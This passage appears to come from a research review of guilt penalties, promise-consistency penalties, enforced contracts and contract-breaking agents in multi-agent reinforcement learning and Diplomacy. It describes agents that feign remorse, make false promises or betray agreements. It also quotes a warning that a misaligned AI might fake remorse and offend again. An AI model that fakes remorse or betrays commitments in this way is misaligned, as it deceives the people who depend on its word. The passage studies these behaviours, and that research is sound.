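
Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. The agents take turns to decide for both over 20 rounds, and the one deciding receives

*R* = (*r* − *w* · max(0, *m* − *y*)) / 30

if it picks the lottery. Here *r* is its own payoff, *y* is its partner's, *m* is the lottery's average payoff, and *w* is the guilt weight. Dividing by 30 only rescales the numbers. The safe option carries no penalty, and neither does a lottery that turns out well for the partner. The table shows the results for four weights.

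| Weight *w* | Share of safe choices | Total payoff per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 | 18.4 |
| People choosing for two | 0.484 | – |

The agents whose weight came from human data came closest to the human rate. Mehta and Shah conclude that measured human feelings can replace some of the hand-tuning, but the evidence for this is weak.

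The estimate of the weight is very imprecise. Its standard error is 7.39, which puts the usual 95 percent interval at roughly −13 to 16, and a negative weight would mean that agents take pleasure in their partners' losses. The *p*-value is 0.44, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up 44 percent of the time if responsibility had no effect on happiness. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result is not significant and treat the number as a starting assumption about the size of the penalty.

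Even with a more precise estimate, the method would fail because the units don't match. The weight is in happiness points per bad outcome, but the reward formula multiplies it by a shortfall in payoff. If the participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would have behaved almost selfishly.

The close match in safe choices does not confirm the weight either. The safe rate rose with every increase in *w*, so some weight was bound to produce a rate near 0.484, and one a little above 1.118 would probably have come closer. Mehta and Shah trained each version once, from a single random seed, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.398 and 0.459 is due to chance. People may also have chosen the safe option because they dislike risking their own money. Comparing the agents with people who chose only for themselves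 would help separate this dislike of risk from guilt.

The lottery's two outcomes lie about 15 points either side of its average, so a guilt weight of 1.118 reduces the deciding agent's reward by an average of 8.4 points per lottery. The agent will gamble only if the lottery's average payoff exceeds the safe payoff by more than that. The penalty makes agents cautious on a partner's behalf, but because both players face the same odds, turning down a lottery with a better average lowers the partner's expected payoff as well as the agent's own. Some of the fall in total payoff from 22.7 to 18.4 may also be due to how the total was calculated. Mehta and Shah define it as the summed return without specifying whether they take it before or after the guilt penalty, and the penalties came to about 2.9 per episode in the same units.

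### Guilt that has to survive competition

Nguyen and colleagues, like Mehta and Shah, trained their agents with guilt built in. Evolutionary models instead start with a mixed population in which agents copy whoever is doing well, and researchers look at whether guilt spreads or dies out. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) point out in *When It's Good to Feel Bad* that such models cannot represent an emotion, only the behaviour that goes with it. In the work described here, guilt is a penalty that an agent incurs after defecting, usually followed by a change of behaviour.

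*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 10 rounds. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner *b* points. When *b* is 2, each player gains 1 point per round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Each agent counts its own defections and takes a guilt penalty of *g* points when the count reaches its threshold. Some agents, called reformers here, then cooperate for the rest of the game.

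Others take the penalty and keep defecting, in effect feigning remorse. In the main version the threshold is zero, so the first defection triggers the penalty. All guilt-prone agents begin by defecting once.

Strategies spread by imitation. One agent compares its score with another's and copies the other's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference. The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal and 73 percent if the other agent is 1 point ahead. The guilt penalty is subtracted from an agent's score here, so guilt helps a strategy spread only if it raises the rest of the score by more than the penalty.

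Pereira and colleagues compared two kinds of guilt. An agent with non-social guilt incurs a penalty whenever it defects, whatever its partner does. An agent with social guilt incurs the penalty for defecting only if its partner cooperated, or defected and then incurred a guilt penalty too. Against an unrepentant defector, it therefore incurs no penalty and goes on defecting. The table shows the average points per round for reformers of each kind when *g* is 1.1.

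| Reformer's guilt | Reformer's score against a defector | Defector's score against the reformer | Reformer's score against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-social | −1.01 | 1.80 | 0.79 |
| Social | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

A reformer with non-social guilt incurs a penalty for its first defection and then cooperates nine times with a partner that never stops defecting. The defector does better against such reformers than they do against each other, so an agent is always better off copying the defector. Changing the size of the guilt penalty doesn't help, since the defector never incurs it. When Pereira and colleagues simulated a population of 100, defectors took over completely at every guilt penalty they tried.

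Social guilt removes the defector's advantage. A defector gets nothing from either another defector or a reformer, while reformers get 0.79 from each other. With *g* at 1.1, the population consisted of reformers 67 percent of the time and of defectors 30 percent. Reformers cooperate with each other in nine rounds out of ten, so the formula that Pereira and colleagues use gives an overall cooperation level of about 64 percent.

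### How much guilt should cost

Pretenders, which take the guilt penalty but keep defecting, can still fool reformers with social guilt because they appear remorseful. But pretenders take the penalty in every round and reformers take it only once, which protects reformers if the penalty, *g*, is large enough. In a population of half pretenders and half reformers, pretenders average 0.4 points and reformers −0.05 when *g* is 0.5. When *g* is 1.1, pretenders average −0.2 and reformers −0.11. The two averages are equal when *g* equals the cost of cooperating, which is 1.

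There is an upper limit as well, since a reformer must recover its one payment through later cooperation. For reformers to do better than both pretenders and plain defectors, Pereira and colleagues show that the guilt cost must satisfy

1 < *g* < 9(*b* − 1)

or between 1 and 9 when *b* is 2. The 9 is the number of rounds left after the first defection, so longer games allow more costly guilt.

In the simulations, though, reformers were the most common type only when *g* was between about 1 and 1.5. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) attributes the narrower range to agents that always cooperate. When *g* is above 1, these agents do better among reformers than the reformers do, because they never incur the guilt penalty. They replace the reformers, and defectors then replace them. Guilt works best when the penalty is just large enough to make pretending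 unprofitable. Raising *b* to 4 widened the range of *g* to between 1 and 5.

Pereira and colleagues also tried higher thresholds, which let an agent defect several times before it feels guilty. If *G* is the threshold, the upper limit on the guilt cost becomes (9 − *G*)(*b* − 1). With *G* at 5 and *b* at 2, the guilt cost must lie between 1 and 4, and two reformers playing each other defect for six rounds and then cooperate for the last four. Reformers could still spread at a wide range of thresholds, but defectors took over when the threshold was too high. Cooperation was highest at the lowest threshold at which reformers were common.

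### Paying to notice a partner's guilt

An agent with social guilt has to find out whether its partner is sorry. Cimpeanu and colleagues added a cost for this, *s*, and put both kinds of guilt into the same population, along with unconditional cooperators and plain defectors. A reformer with social guilt now does better than a plain defector only if

*g* + 11*s* < 9(*b* − 1)

The monitoring cost counts eleven times as much as guilt because the agent incurs it in all ten rounds with a defector and once more with its own kind. Pretenders set a lower limit on *g* of 1 + *s*/9. When *b* is 2, no value of *g* satisfies both conditions if *s* exceeds about 0.72.

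Another problem arises if monitoring reduces an agent's payoff even slightly. When everyone around is guilt-prone, agents with non-social guilt do better because they skip the unnecessary checking. They spread, defectors exploit them and spread in turn, and social guilt can then invade the defectors. In a population where anyone can meet anyone, this cycle left social guilt common only when this reduction was small, with a peak where *g* was close to 1, and non-social guilt did not establish itself.

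Guilt did much better when agents could meet and copy only their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a square grid, each with four neighbours, and 1,000 agents on networks where a few agents have very many connections and most have few. On the grid with *b* at 2 and monitoring costs of 0 or 0.1, social guilt dominated for guilt costs from about 1 to 8, a far wider range than when agents were not limited to neighbours. With *b* at 4, unconditional cooperators often dominated, but social guilt became dominant when *g* was high. Some non-social guilt survived at intermediate guilt costs when monitoring had a cost. On the uneven networks with *b* at 4, non-social guilt became common at nearly all the costs tested, and cooperation was higher than on the grid.

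Neighbours on the grid can protect reformers with non-social guilt, which cannot protect themselves from defectors. Suppose *b* is 4, *g* is 1, and a straight border separates these reformers from plain defectors. A reformer on the border has three reformers and one defector as neighbours. It gets 2.6 from each reformer and −1 from the defector, or 6.8 in total. The defector across the border gets 3.6 from its one reforming neighbour and nothing from the other three. The defector is therefore likely to copy the reformer, even though it earns more in their own encounter. In a fully mixed population with equal numbers of each, the defector would do better, averaging 1.8 per encounter to the reformer's 0.8. When *b* is 2, the defector also does better at the border, with a total of 1.8 to the reformer's 1.4, which fits the weaker results for non-social guilt at the lower benefit.

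Clusters protect any cooperator in this way, guilt-prone or not, so guilt doesn't explain all the cooperation on the networks. The models' six strategies also leave out an obvious competitor, tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Social guilt resembles this well-known form of conditional cooperation but adds a guilt penalty, which tit-for-tat doesn't need. The simulations show that guilt can survive among the strategies tested, but not that it resists exploitation better than plain reciprocity.

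Survival may matter less to a designer than it does in these models. Nguyen's guilt penalty affects what an agent learns but isn't deducted from the points it earns in the game, and a designer doesn't have to let agents copy the highest scorer. The selection pressure returns if people choose which agents to deploy by comparing their points.

### A conscience that others can see

Social guilt depends on agents being able to tell whether a partner has incurred a penalty for defecting. Economists had already met the same condition when they asked how a conscience could survive among people who prosper without one. In 1987, Robert Frank argued that its survival depends on whether other people can recognise it.

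In this version of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, people with a conscience always cooperate and everyone else always defects. People with a conscience always earn less if nobody can tell the two groups apart, just as keeping a promise always earned less than breaking it. If everyone can tell them apart at a glance, people with a conscience deal only with each other and earn 3, while the rest are left to deal with each other and earn 1.

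Frank's more interesting case lies in between, where telling the two types apart takes effort. Suppose checking lowers the payoff by 0.6 points. A person with a conscience can check and earn 2.4, or trust anyone and earn 3*f* on average, where *f* is the share of people with a conscience. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while *f* is below 80 percent. Above that level, people stop checking, so defectors prosper and multiply. If the share falls below it, people check, and defectors can deal only with each other. The share settles at around 80 percent, and both types survive.

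Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, proved more general results for two-person games between randomly matched players. In their model, players act on their preferences, but the actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. When players can see each other's preferences, only an efficient outcome can be stable, which rules out mutual defection in this Prisoner's Dilemma. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the actual payoffs, and the only one here is mutual defection. A player with a hidden conscience gets a lower payoff by acting on it, and others don't treat that player any better for having it.

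The result for hidden preferences is less discouraging in a Stag Hunt, because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. Trapping hares together is also an equilibrium, and either can persist. Guilt or prosocial preferences may help players reach the stag equilibrium, which is better for them.

For outcomes in which players do not randomise, Dekel and colleagues found that both conclusions mostly hold when observation is almost perfect or almost absent. The exception is inefficient strict equilibria, such as mutual defection and joint hare trapping, where each player would lose by switching alone. These outcomes are stable when preferences are completely hidden, but may become unstable if there is even a tiny chance that a player sees the other's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that this instability arises only if the player sees the other's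 preferences fully, however rarely that happens. If players receive signals that are almost uninformative, all strict equilibria remain stable no matter how often the signals arrive.

Whether agents are matched at random also matters. On the networks, non-social guilt survived without agents having to detect it, because guilt-prone agents mostly interacted with one another. Wang and colleagues similarly produced cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest by grouping cooperative agents together.

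A visible conscience is also less useful if others can fake one. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, Rosenstock says that a present-day chatbot loses basically nothing by apologizing, and that a misaligned AI whose workings nobody can inspect might feign remorse and then offend again. In the model of Pereira and colleagues, such an apology corresponds to a guilt penalty of zero, well below the level at which faking guilt stops being advantageous.

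## Penalising agents that break their own announcements

Guilt penalties depend on what happens to a partner. A consistency penalty depends only on whether an agent does what it said it would do. The agent announces an action, then acts, and receives

reward = payoff from the game − *k* · *b*

where *b* is 1 if the action differs from the announcement and 0 if it matches. The designer chooses *k*, in points. (The letter had other uses in the Stag Hunt studies.) It plays the same part as β in the model of human promising, the dislike of breaking one's word as such. The designer also has to fix what each message means, since otherwise no program can check an action against it.

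### Which promises a penalty can hold

Suppose two agents announce "cooperate" or "defect" at the same time, see each other's announcement, and then act at the same time. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. An agent that has announced defection will defect, since that earns more and avoids the penalty. An agent that has announced cooperation faces the following choice.

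| | Keeps its promise | Breaks its promise | Keeps it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | *R* | *T* − *k* | *k* ≥ *T* − *R* |
| Partner defects | *S* | *P* − *k* | *k* ≥ *P* − *S* |

Ideally, an agent would keep its promise against a cooperator and break it against a defector. This requires a *k* of at least *T* − *R* but less than *P* − *S*, which is possible only if the agent gains less by betraying a cooperator than it loses by cooperating with a defector.

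In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no penalty *k* for breaking a promise to cooperate can both deter an agent from betraying a cooperator and leave it willing to defect against a defector. The first requires *k* to be above 2, the gain from betraying a cooperator, and the second requires it to be below 1, the loss from cooperating with a defector. A penalty between 1 and 2 produces the reverse of both aims. At 1.5, a promiser betrays a cooperator because it gets 3.5 for doing so and 3 for keeping its word, but it cooperates with a defector because it gets 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting.

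At 2.5 every promise holds, and the agents can predict each other's actions from the announcements. The table shows what an agent earns.

| | Partner promises to cooperate | Partner announces defection |
|---|---|---|
| Agent promises to cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Agent announces defection | 5 | 1 |

These are the payoffs of the original game, so the dilemma has moved from the actions to the announcements. Announcing defection is better whatever the partner announces. Two agents that learn this will both announce defection, defect, and earn 1 point each, and raising *k* further does not change this. Neither agent breaks its word, so a test that counted broken promises would give them a perfect score.

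### A game in which promises help

Now let the payoffs be 4, 3, 1 and −2. The gain from betraying a cooperator is 1 and the loss from cooperating with a defector is 3, so a penalty of 2 lies between them. If both agents promise to cooperate and do so, each gets 3, while an agent that breaks its promise gets 4 − 2 = 2. If an agent instead announces defection, its partner's promise lapses, both defect, and the announcer gets 1. Mutual promises can therefore sustain cooperation.

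Penalties for breaking announcements don't guarantee cooperation. After both agents have promised to cooperate, each should do so only if it thinks its partner is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate, because cooperating with a defector earns −2 and breaking the promise earns 1 − 2 = −1. Agents that both announce defection also have no reason to change. The penalty turns the game into something like a Stag Hunt, in which agents can still settle on the worse outcome.

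*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) reports that random exploration can increase cooperation in simulated populations that use cheap talk, although the benefit shrinks when the dilemma is severe.

Heller and Sturrock (2020), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, found that penalties can be too weak or too strong in a game where effort takes any value from 0 to 1. Two partners promise a level of effort and then choose one. Each receives

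*xy* − *cx*²/2 − λ(*s* − *x*)²/2

where *x* is one's own effort, *y* is the partner's, *s* is the effort one promised, and *c* is the cost of effort, between 1 and 2. The weight λ measures the dislike of breaking a promise. When λ is 0, each partner does best with an effort of *y*/*c*, slightly less than the other's, so both end up at zero. Otherwise the best effort is (*y* + λ*s*)/(*c* + λ), which moves towards the promised level as λ grows.

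When both partners have a low λ, neither's promise is credible. When both have a very high λ, their efforts hardly respond to each other, so neither can encourage the other by promising more. Each tries to promise a little less than the other until both promise nothing, which is also the problem with the 2.5-point penalty. At intermediate values of λ, a promise is credible and the partner still has enough freedom to respond by working harder.

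The range can be wide when *c*, the burden of effort, is low. With *c* at 1.1, the equations imply that both partners make the largest possible promise if they share a λ between about 0.03 and 7.8. At a λ of 1, each promises an effort of 1, delivers 0.91, and earns 0.37 before the penalty, compared with 0.45 if both delivered in full.

Heller and Sturrock report that their main conclusions also hold for a fixed penalty. But in their game, unlike the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, effort becomes more worthwhile as the partner works harder. The game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −2 has the same property, since an agent loses less by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector. A designer can check a game for this property before training any agents.

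### Partners that pay nothing for lying

So far both agents have had the penalty. In the second game, a partner without the penalty can promise to cooperate, then defect and earn 4 points, while the agent that keeps its promise gets −2.

Suppose a share *f* of a population has the penalty, everyone promises, and nobody can tell which agents have it. The keepers average 5*f* − 2 points and the exploiters 3*f* + 1. A keeper can always get 1 point by announcing defection, so it should promise only if *f* is at least 60 percent. At 80 percent, keepers average 2 points, more than they would get by announcing defection, but exploiters average 3.4, so anyone who selects agents by score will select the exploiters.

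Heller and Sturrock avoid this problem by assuming that partners see each other's λ before they promise. Under that assumption, learning or imitation favours an intermediate λ, and a population that shares it is stable. The disposition persists because others can respond to it, as with Frank's visible conscience.

A visible penalty can even benefit the agent it applies to. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a game that helps to show this. A leader's first action earns it 1 point more than its second, whatever the follower does. The follower wants to match the leader, so it responds to the first action, and the leader earns 2. If the leader could bind itself to the second action, the follower would switch and the leader would earn 3. Breaking that commitment would gain the leader 1 point, so a penalty of just over 1 would make it keep the commitment.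 The follower will switch only if it knows about the penalty.

If an agent's penalty for lying is hidden, it can benefit by imitating agents with larger penalties. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) models a sender that advises a long series of receivers about a fact that only the sender can observe at the time. The sender gains 1 point whenever a receiver takes the action the sender wants, and it pays a fixed cost for each lie. The receivers know its record but not its cost. When every possible cost is below 1, a patient sender with any cost except the highest can do better than it could if the receivers knew its cost, because they think its cost might be higher than it is. Pei's senders make statements about facts, not promises, but an agent with a small penalty *k* could benefit in the same way if its partners could not inspect its reward.

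### Conditional promises

An agent that can make only unconditional promises has to take a risk before it knows what its partner will say. With conditional promises, it could instead announce "I will cooperate if you promise to cooperate". If the partner announces defection, the condition fails, so the agent can defect without a penalty.

This solves the problem with announcements in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. With a penalty of 2.5, two agents that make conditional promises meet each other's conditions, cooperate, and get 3 points each. An agent that announces defection to a conditional promiser gets 1 instead of 5. If both agents can choose only between these two announcements, announcing defection is never better than making a conditional promise, and it is worse when the partner makes a conditional promise. But against a partner that promises unconditionally, announcing defection still earns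 5, while a conditional promise earns 3.

*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) includes a similar strategy in its simulated populations. Players using it always signal that they intend to cooperate, but cooperate only if their partner sends the same signal. The model can impose a reasoning cost on strategies that take signals into account. When the cost is high enough, these strategies die out, leaving unconditional cooperators and defectors in something close to an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

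Applying the penalty only when the partner has made the right promise does not protect the agent from a partner that lies. An exploiter without the penalty can send that promise, defect, and earn 5 points while the conditional promiser gets 0. The designer could also waive the penalty whenever the partner defects. Social guilt works similarly in the model of Pereira and colleagues, where it applies only if the partner cooperated or showed remorse. With *k* at 2.5, an agent with this rule keeps its promise if it estimates at least a two-thirds chance that its partner will cooperate. It can still lose a round to a convincing liar, but it has no reason to keep cooperating once it expects defection.

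Reputation can help expose liars. In *Words are not Wind* (2023), simulated players make public joint commitments in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their conduct affects their reputations. Cooperation was high almost wherever its benefits exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and arranging the commitment. However, at intermediate benefits, one strategy of faking commitment survived alongside several cooperative ones, and cooperation fell somewhat when benefits were very high relative to the cost of the arrangement.

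### Adding a dislike of inequality

*Promises, Threats and Fairness* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) adds a preference for keeping one's word to the Fehr–Schmidt model of inequity aversion. In the paper's experiment, a seller could invest 60 Swedish kronor to create 100, and a buyer then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller rejected the proposal, the buyer got nothing and the seller lost the 60. When buyers could send a message before the investment, their average offer rose from 49 to 70 kronor. Buyers always kept their promises. Sellers who could send messages threatened to reject low offers, but rarely followed through.

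Inequity aversion helps explain the difference. Keeping a promise to share fairly is consistent with disliking inequality, but carrying out a threat can conflict with it. If the seller accepts 50 kronor, the seller's payoff is −10 and the buyer's is 50. If the seller rejects the offer, the payoffs are −60 and 0. The gap is 60 either way, so rejection costs the seller 50 kronor without making the outcome fairer. With any higher offer, rejection makes the gap wider.

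The same combination can also work in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. Suppose an agent loses 0.3 points for every point by which it is ahead of its partner, and has a consistency penalty of *k* = 0.75. If it has promised to cooperate, it gets 5 − 1.5 − 0.75 = 2.75 for betraying a cooperator, less than the 3 it gets for keeping its word. Against a defector, it gets 0.25 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so it breaks its promise and defects. Both penalties are necessary, because without the promise the agent would get 3.5 for defecting on a cooperator, and without the inequity penalty no value of *k* would produce both behaviours.

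A consistency penalty on its own applies to threats as well as promises. An agent that announces it will punish a partner loses *k* if it relents, so the penalty may also train it to carry out harmful threats. The designer can avoid this by applying the penalty only when the announced action would benefit the partner.

### Agents that can talk but lose nothing by lying

Very few experiments, if any, appear to deduct reward from learning agents for acting against their own announcements. The derivations above are therefore predictions about what such agents would learn. The closest evidence comes from agents that can exchange messages without losing reward.

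Garrido-Merchán points out that when messages are free, a message affects the speaker's reward only through what the listener does. Agents can always settle into sending meaningless messages that listeners ignore, because neither speaker nor listener gains by changing its behaviour alone.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items. The agents took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's proposal, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns. Selfish agents received the value of their own items, while prosocial agents received the combined value of both agents' items.

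In one version, the agents could not see each other's proposals and communicated only through strings of symbols with no set meaning. The table shows the average share of the highest possible joint reward that agents achieved with these strings and with no communication.

| | No communication | Symbols only |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Prosocial agents | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol. In prosocial pairs, the agent that moved second learned to tell its partner what it wanted. A classifier given the messages and the item pool could identify 81 percent of that agent's hidden values, compared with 25 percent for selfish agents and 20 percent by chance. Selfish agents did learn to divide the items fairly when they could see each other's proposals, which bound the proposer if the partner accepted.

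The symbols conveyed preferences, so this did not test promises. It does suggest that selfish agents may never develop a language for making promises, and that a designer who wants to penalise broken promises will have to supply the messages.

Prosocial agents were also easy to exploit. Cao and colleagues trained one selfish agent with a community of ten, half of them prosocial. The selfish agent obtained nearly all of the available reward when it exchanged symbols with the prosocial agents. When they exchanged proposals and the selfish agent moved first, it obtained 82 percent if it couldn't tell its partners apart and nearly all if it could. A prosocial agent has reason to accept a lopsided offer because it counts its partner's points as its own and refusing may leave both with nothing.

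Languages that agents invent may also be useless with strangers. One community of prosocial agents developed a helpful code. The five partners had all trained with the same agent, but each used the symbols differently, so a newcomer would have no way to recognise a promise.

### When words match actions and nobody listens

Researchers sometimes measure whether an agent's messages predict its next action. One such measure, speaker consistency, is

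*SC* = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) · log[*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*m*))]

where *p*(*a*, *m*) is how often message *m* comes with action *a*, *p*(*a*) and *p*(*m*) are how often each occurs overall, and the sum runs over all pairs. The score is zero if the messages reveal nothing about the actions. With two equally common actions, it can reach about 0.69.

Speaker consistency measures how much an agent's messages reveal about its actions, not whether the agent keeps its commitments. An agent that always does the opposite of what it announces can therefore get the highest score, while one that always promises to cooperate and does so gets zero because its message never varies.

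In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found a further problem, which is that an agent's messages can correlate with its actions even when they influence no one. Their agents played one-round games with new, random payoffs each time, and both agents sent a message before acting. When each agent had two actions, speaker consistency was 0.20, well above the level for random messages, and one agent seemed to be signalling what it would do. Speaker consistency was still 0.20 when the researchers trained agents with every message replaced by a random one before the partner could see it.

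This happened because each agent used the same neural-network layers to choose its message and its action, so information about the action leaked into the message. With separate networks, the score dropped to 0.03. When Lowe and colleagues varied the message that a trained agent received, its choice of action barely changed in 89 percent of the two-action games and 99.9 percent of the eight-action games. The agents could see the payoffs, which alone predicted their partner's action about as well as the payoffs and message together.

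A consistency penalty could also produce announcements that match actions perfectly but that partners ignore. An experiment on such a penalty should therefore change the announcements and check whether the partners who receive them respond. It should also report how often agents promise to cooperate, since the agents in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game keep their word by announcing defection.

Garrido-Merchán describes another intrinsic reward, used by Jaques and colleagues in 2019, that is based on the causal effect of an agent's messages on its listeners. This encourages the agent to send messages that others act on, but a successful lie also earns the reward.

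### Agreements that the environment enforces

Researchers have had more success with agreements that agents cannot break. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents, and the contract takes effect only if all of them accept. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Under one contract, a defector transfers 1.5 points to its partner. A lone defector and its partner then get −1.5 each, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Selfish agents should accept the contract, because they would otherwise both defect.

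Unlike a consistency penalty, the payment compensates the injured partner and applies to every agent that accepts the contract, including one with no inclination to keep its word. Christoffersen and colleagues note that there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract", because an agent maximises its reward after the transfers.

They also proved that selfish agents reach the highest total reward in every equilibrium that rules out empty threats, provided there is a rich enough set of contracts, one proposer and full information. However, the proposer can keep the entire gain. In Cleanup, their contracts gave an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, an agent handed over up to 10 points for eating an apple with few other apples nearby.

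Agents first practised under random contracts and then learned which contracts to propose and accept. In Cleanup, Harvest and a traffic game, with up to eight agents, they almost always did at least as well as a single program trained to control all the agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for selfish agents to do well without a contract.

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) enforce actions instead of payments. Each step of a game has three stages.

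1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If all agents commit, the environment carries out the proposals. Otherwise each agent chooses its action freely.

An agent learns a separate policy for each of the three stages and trains all of them to increase its own long-term reward. Unlike ordinary learners, which treat other agents as part of the environment, it also estimates how a different proposal would change the others' willingness to commit, and adjusts its proposals accordingly. An optional term discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if everyone acted independently.

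In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, the probabilities of proposing cooperation and committing to it both rose to about 1, and the pair's total reward reached −2, compared with −4 for mutual defection. The contract method ended in mutual defection here, although it had reached full cooperation in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of hand-written contract rules, which suggests that much of the earlier success depended on choosing suitable contracts in advance.

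The method also worked in longer games. In one, two agents started at opposite ends of a line. For each step an agent advanced towards the other's end, it gained 1 point per round and the other lost 2. The agents learned to stay where they started. In another game, an agent could gain 2 points only if its partner lost 1, so no agreement about a single round could benefit both. Once the agents could commit to several rounds at a time, they took turns, and each gained a net 1 point every two rounds. In a public goods game with 2, 3, 5 or 10 agents, the agents agreed to the joint proposal more than 99 percent of the time.

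These agents refuse to commit to cooperating with a partner that openly proposes defection, and they then defect themselves, so such a partner cannot exploit them. However, they learned to accept plans in which they defect and their partner cooperates, so they have no concern for fairness. The environment also carries out every agreed plan, so they never meet a partner that commits and then defects, as some agents built for the board game Diplomacy do.

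The agents learned to make agreements but had no opportunity to learn to keep them. The policy they use without a joint commitment does not depend on the proposals, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma its probability of cooperating fell to zero. If the environment stopped enforcing agreements and left the choice of action to this policy, both agents would agree to cooperate and then defect.

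## Agreements and betrayal in Diplomacy-playing agents

Players of the board game Diplomacy, unlike Zhu and colleagues' agents, often face partners who agree to a plan and then do something else. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 provinces known as supply centres. Units can support each other's attacks even when they belong to different players, so players gain a lot by coordinating. Before each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs. They then issue their orders simultaneously, and nothing binds them to what they said.

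### How the agents reach agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, began with agents that could play the game but not communicate. The agents had learned by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate each player's chance of winning from the current position. The researchers froze both networks and added two procedures for making contracts about the next turn.

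In the first procedure, each pair of players can make only one contract, a promise of peace under which neither may attack the other's units or enter the other's supply centres. To decide whether to propose it, an agent simulates the next turn many times with the contract and many times without it. The agent proposes peace if the contract raises its own average chance of winning, and the contract takes effect if both players propose it.

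In the second procedure, agents bargain over exact moves. Each agent can propose one contract to every other player, listing all the orders that both sides will give. It then chooses one contract from those it has proposed or received, and a deal stands only if both sides choose the same one. An agent looks for contracts with a high value of

(*d*₁ − *n*₁) · (*d*₂ − *n*₂)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two players' chances of winning with the deal, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their chances without it. Game theorists call the deal that maximises this product the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose each player has a 14 percent chance without a deal. A contract that raises the chances to 20 and 15 percent scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 17 percent scores 3 × 3 = 9. The agent favours the second, although the first would be better for it, because a partner is more likely to accept a balanced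 offer. The estimates of *n*₁ and *n*₂ also allow for deals that either player could make with someone else.

Kramár and colleagues first made the contracts binding and ran 10,000 games for each mix of negotiating and silent agents. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents when contracts specified exact moves, and up to 56 percent more often with peace contracts. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game.

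### Partners that break contracts

The next experiments let agents break contracts. The original negotiators still kept all of theirs, because their program let them choose only moves that the contracts permitted. This has the same effect as a consistency penalty larger than any possible gain. The negotiators also assumed that their partners would keep their contracts, and they continued to make contracts with partners that had broken one.

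Kramár and colleagues set two kinds of deviator against the negotiators. A simple deviator agrees to contracts and then ignores them when choosing its moves. A conditional deviator simulates the turn assuming its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever a forbidden move looks better than every permitted one. Even the simple deviators clearly beat the negotiators, and the conditional deviators won two to three times as often.

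An exact-move contract is especially useful to a deviator because it reveals every order the partner will give. The agent that keeps its word is therefore at a disadvantage, both because it cannot change its moves and because its opponent knows them.

### Shunning and punishment

Kramár and colleagues then changed only how the negotiators responded to a broken contract. A shunning agent makes no further contracts with a player that has broken one with it. A sanctioning agent spends the rest of the game choosing moves that maximise

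own chance of winning − α · deviator's chance of winning

with α set to 1. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* describes it as "an opponent with a grudge". Suppose one move raises the agent's own chance by 2 percentage points and leaves the deviator's unchanged, while another raises its own by 1 point and lowers the deviator's by 3. The moves score 2 and 4, so the agent picks the second.

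Shunning greatly reduced the conditional deviators' advantage and reversed it in some mixes of agents. Sanctioning worked better, and when sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioning agent.

The shunning and sanctioning agents kept their own contracts as strictly as the original negotiators did. Much of the original negotiators' weakness therefore came from trusting partners that had already betrayed them, rather than from keeping their word. Conditional cooperation protected agents only when enough other players also practised it.

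### A deviator that waits for its moment

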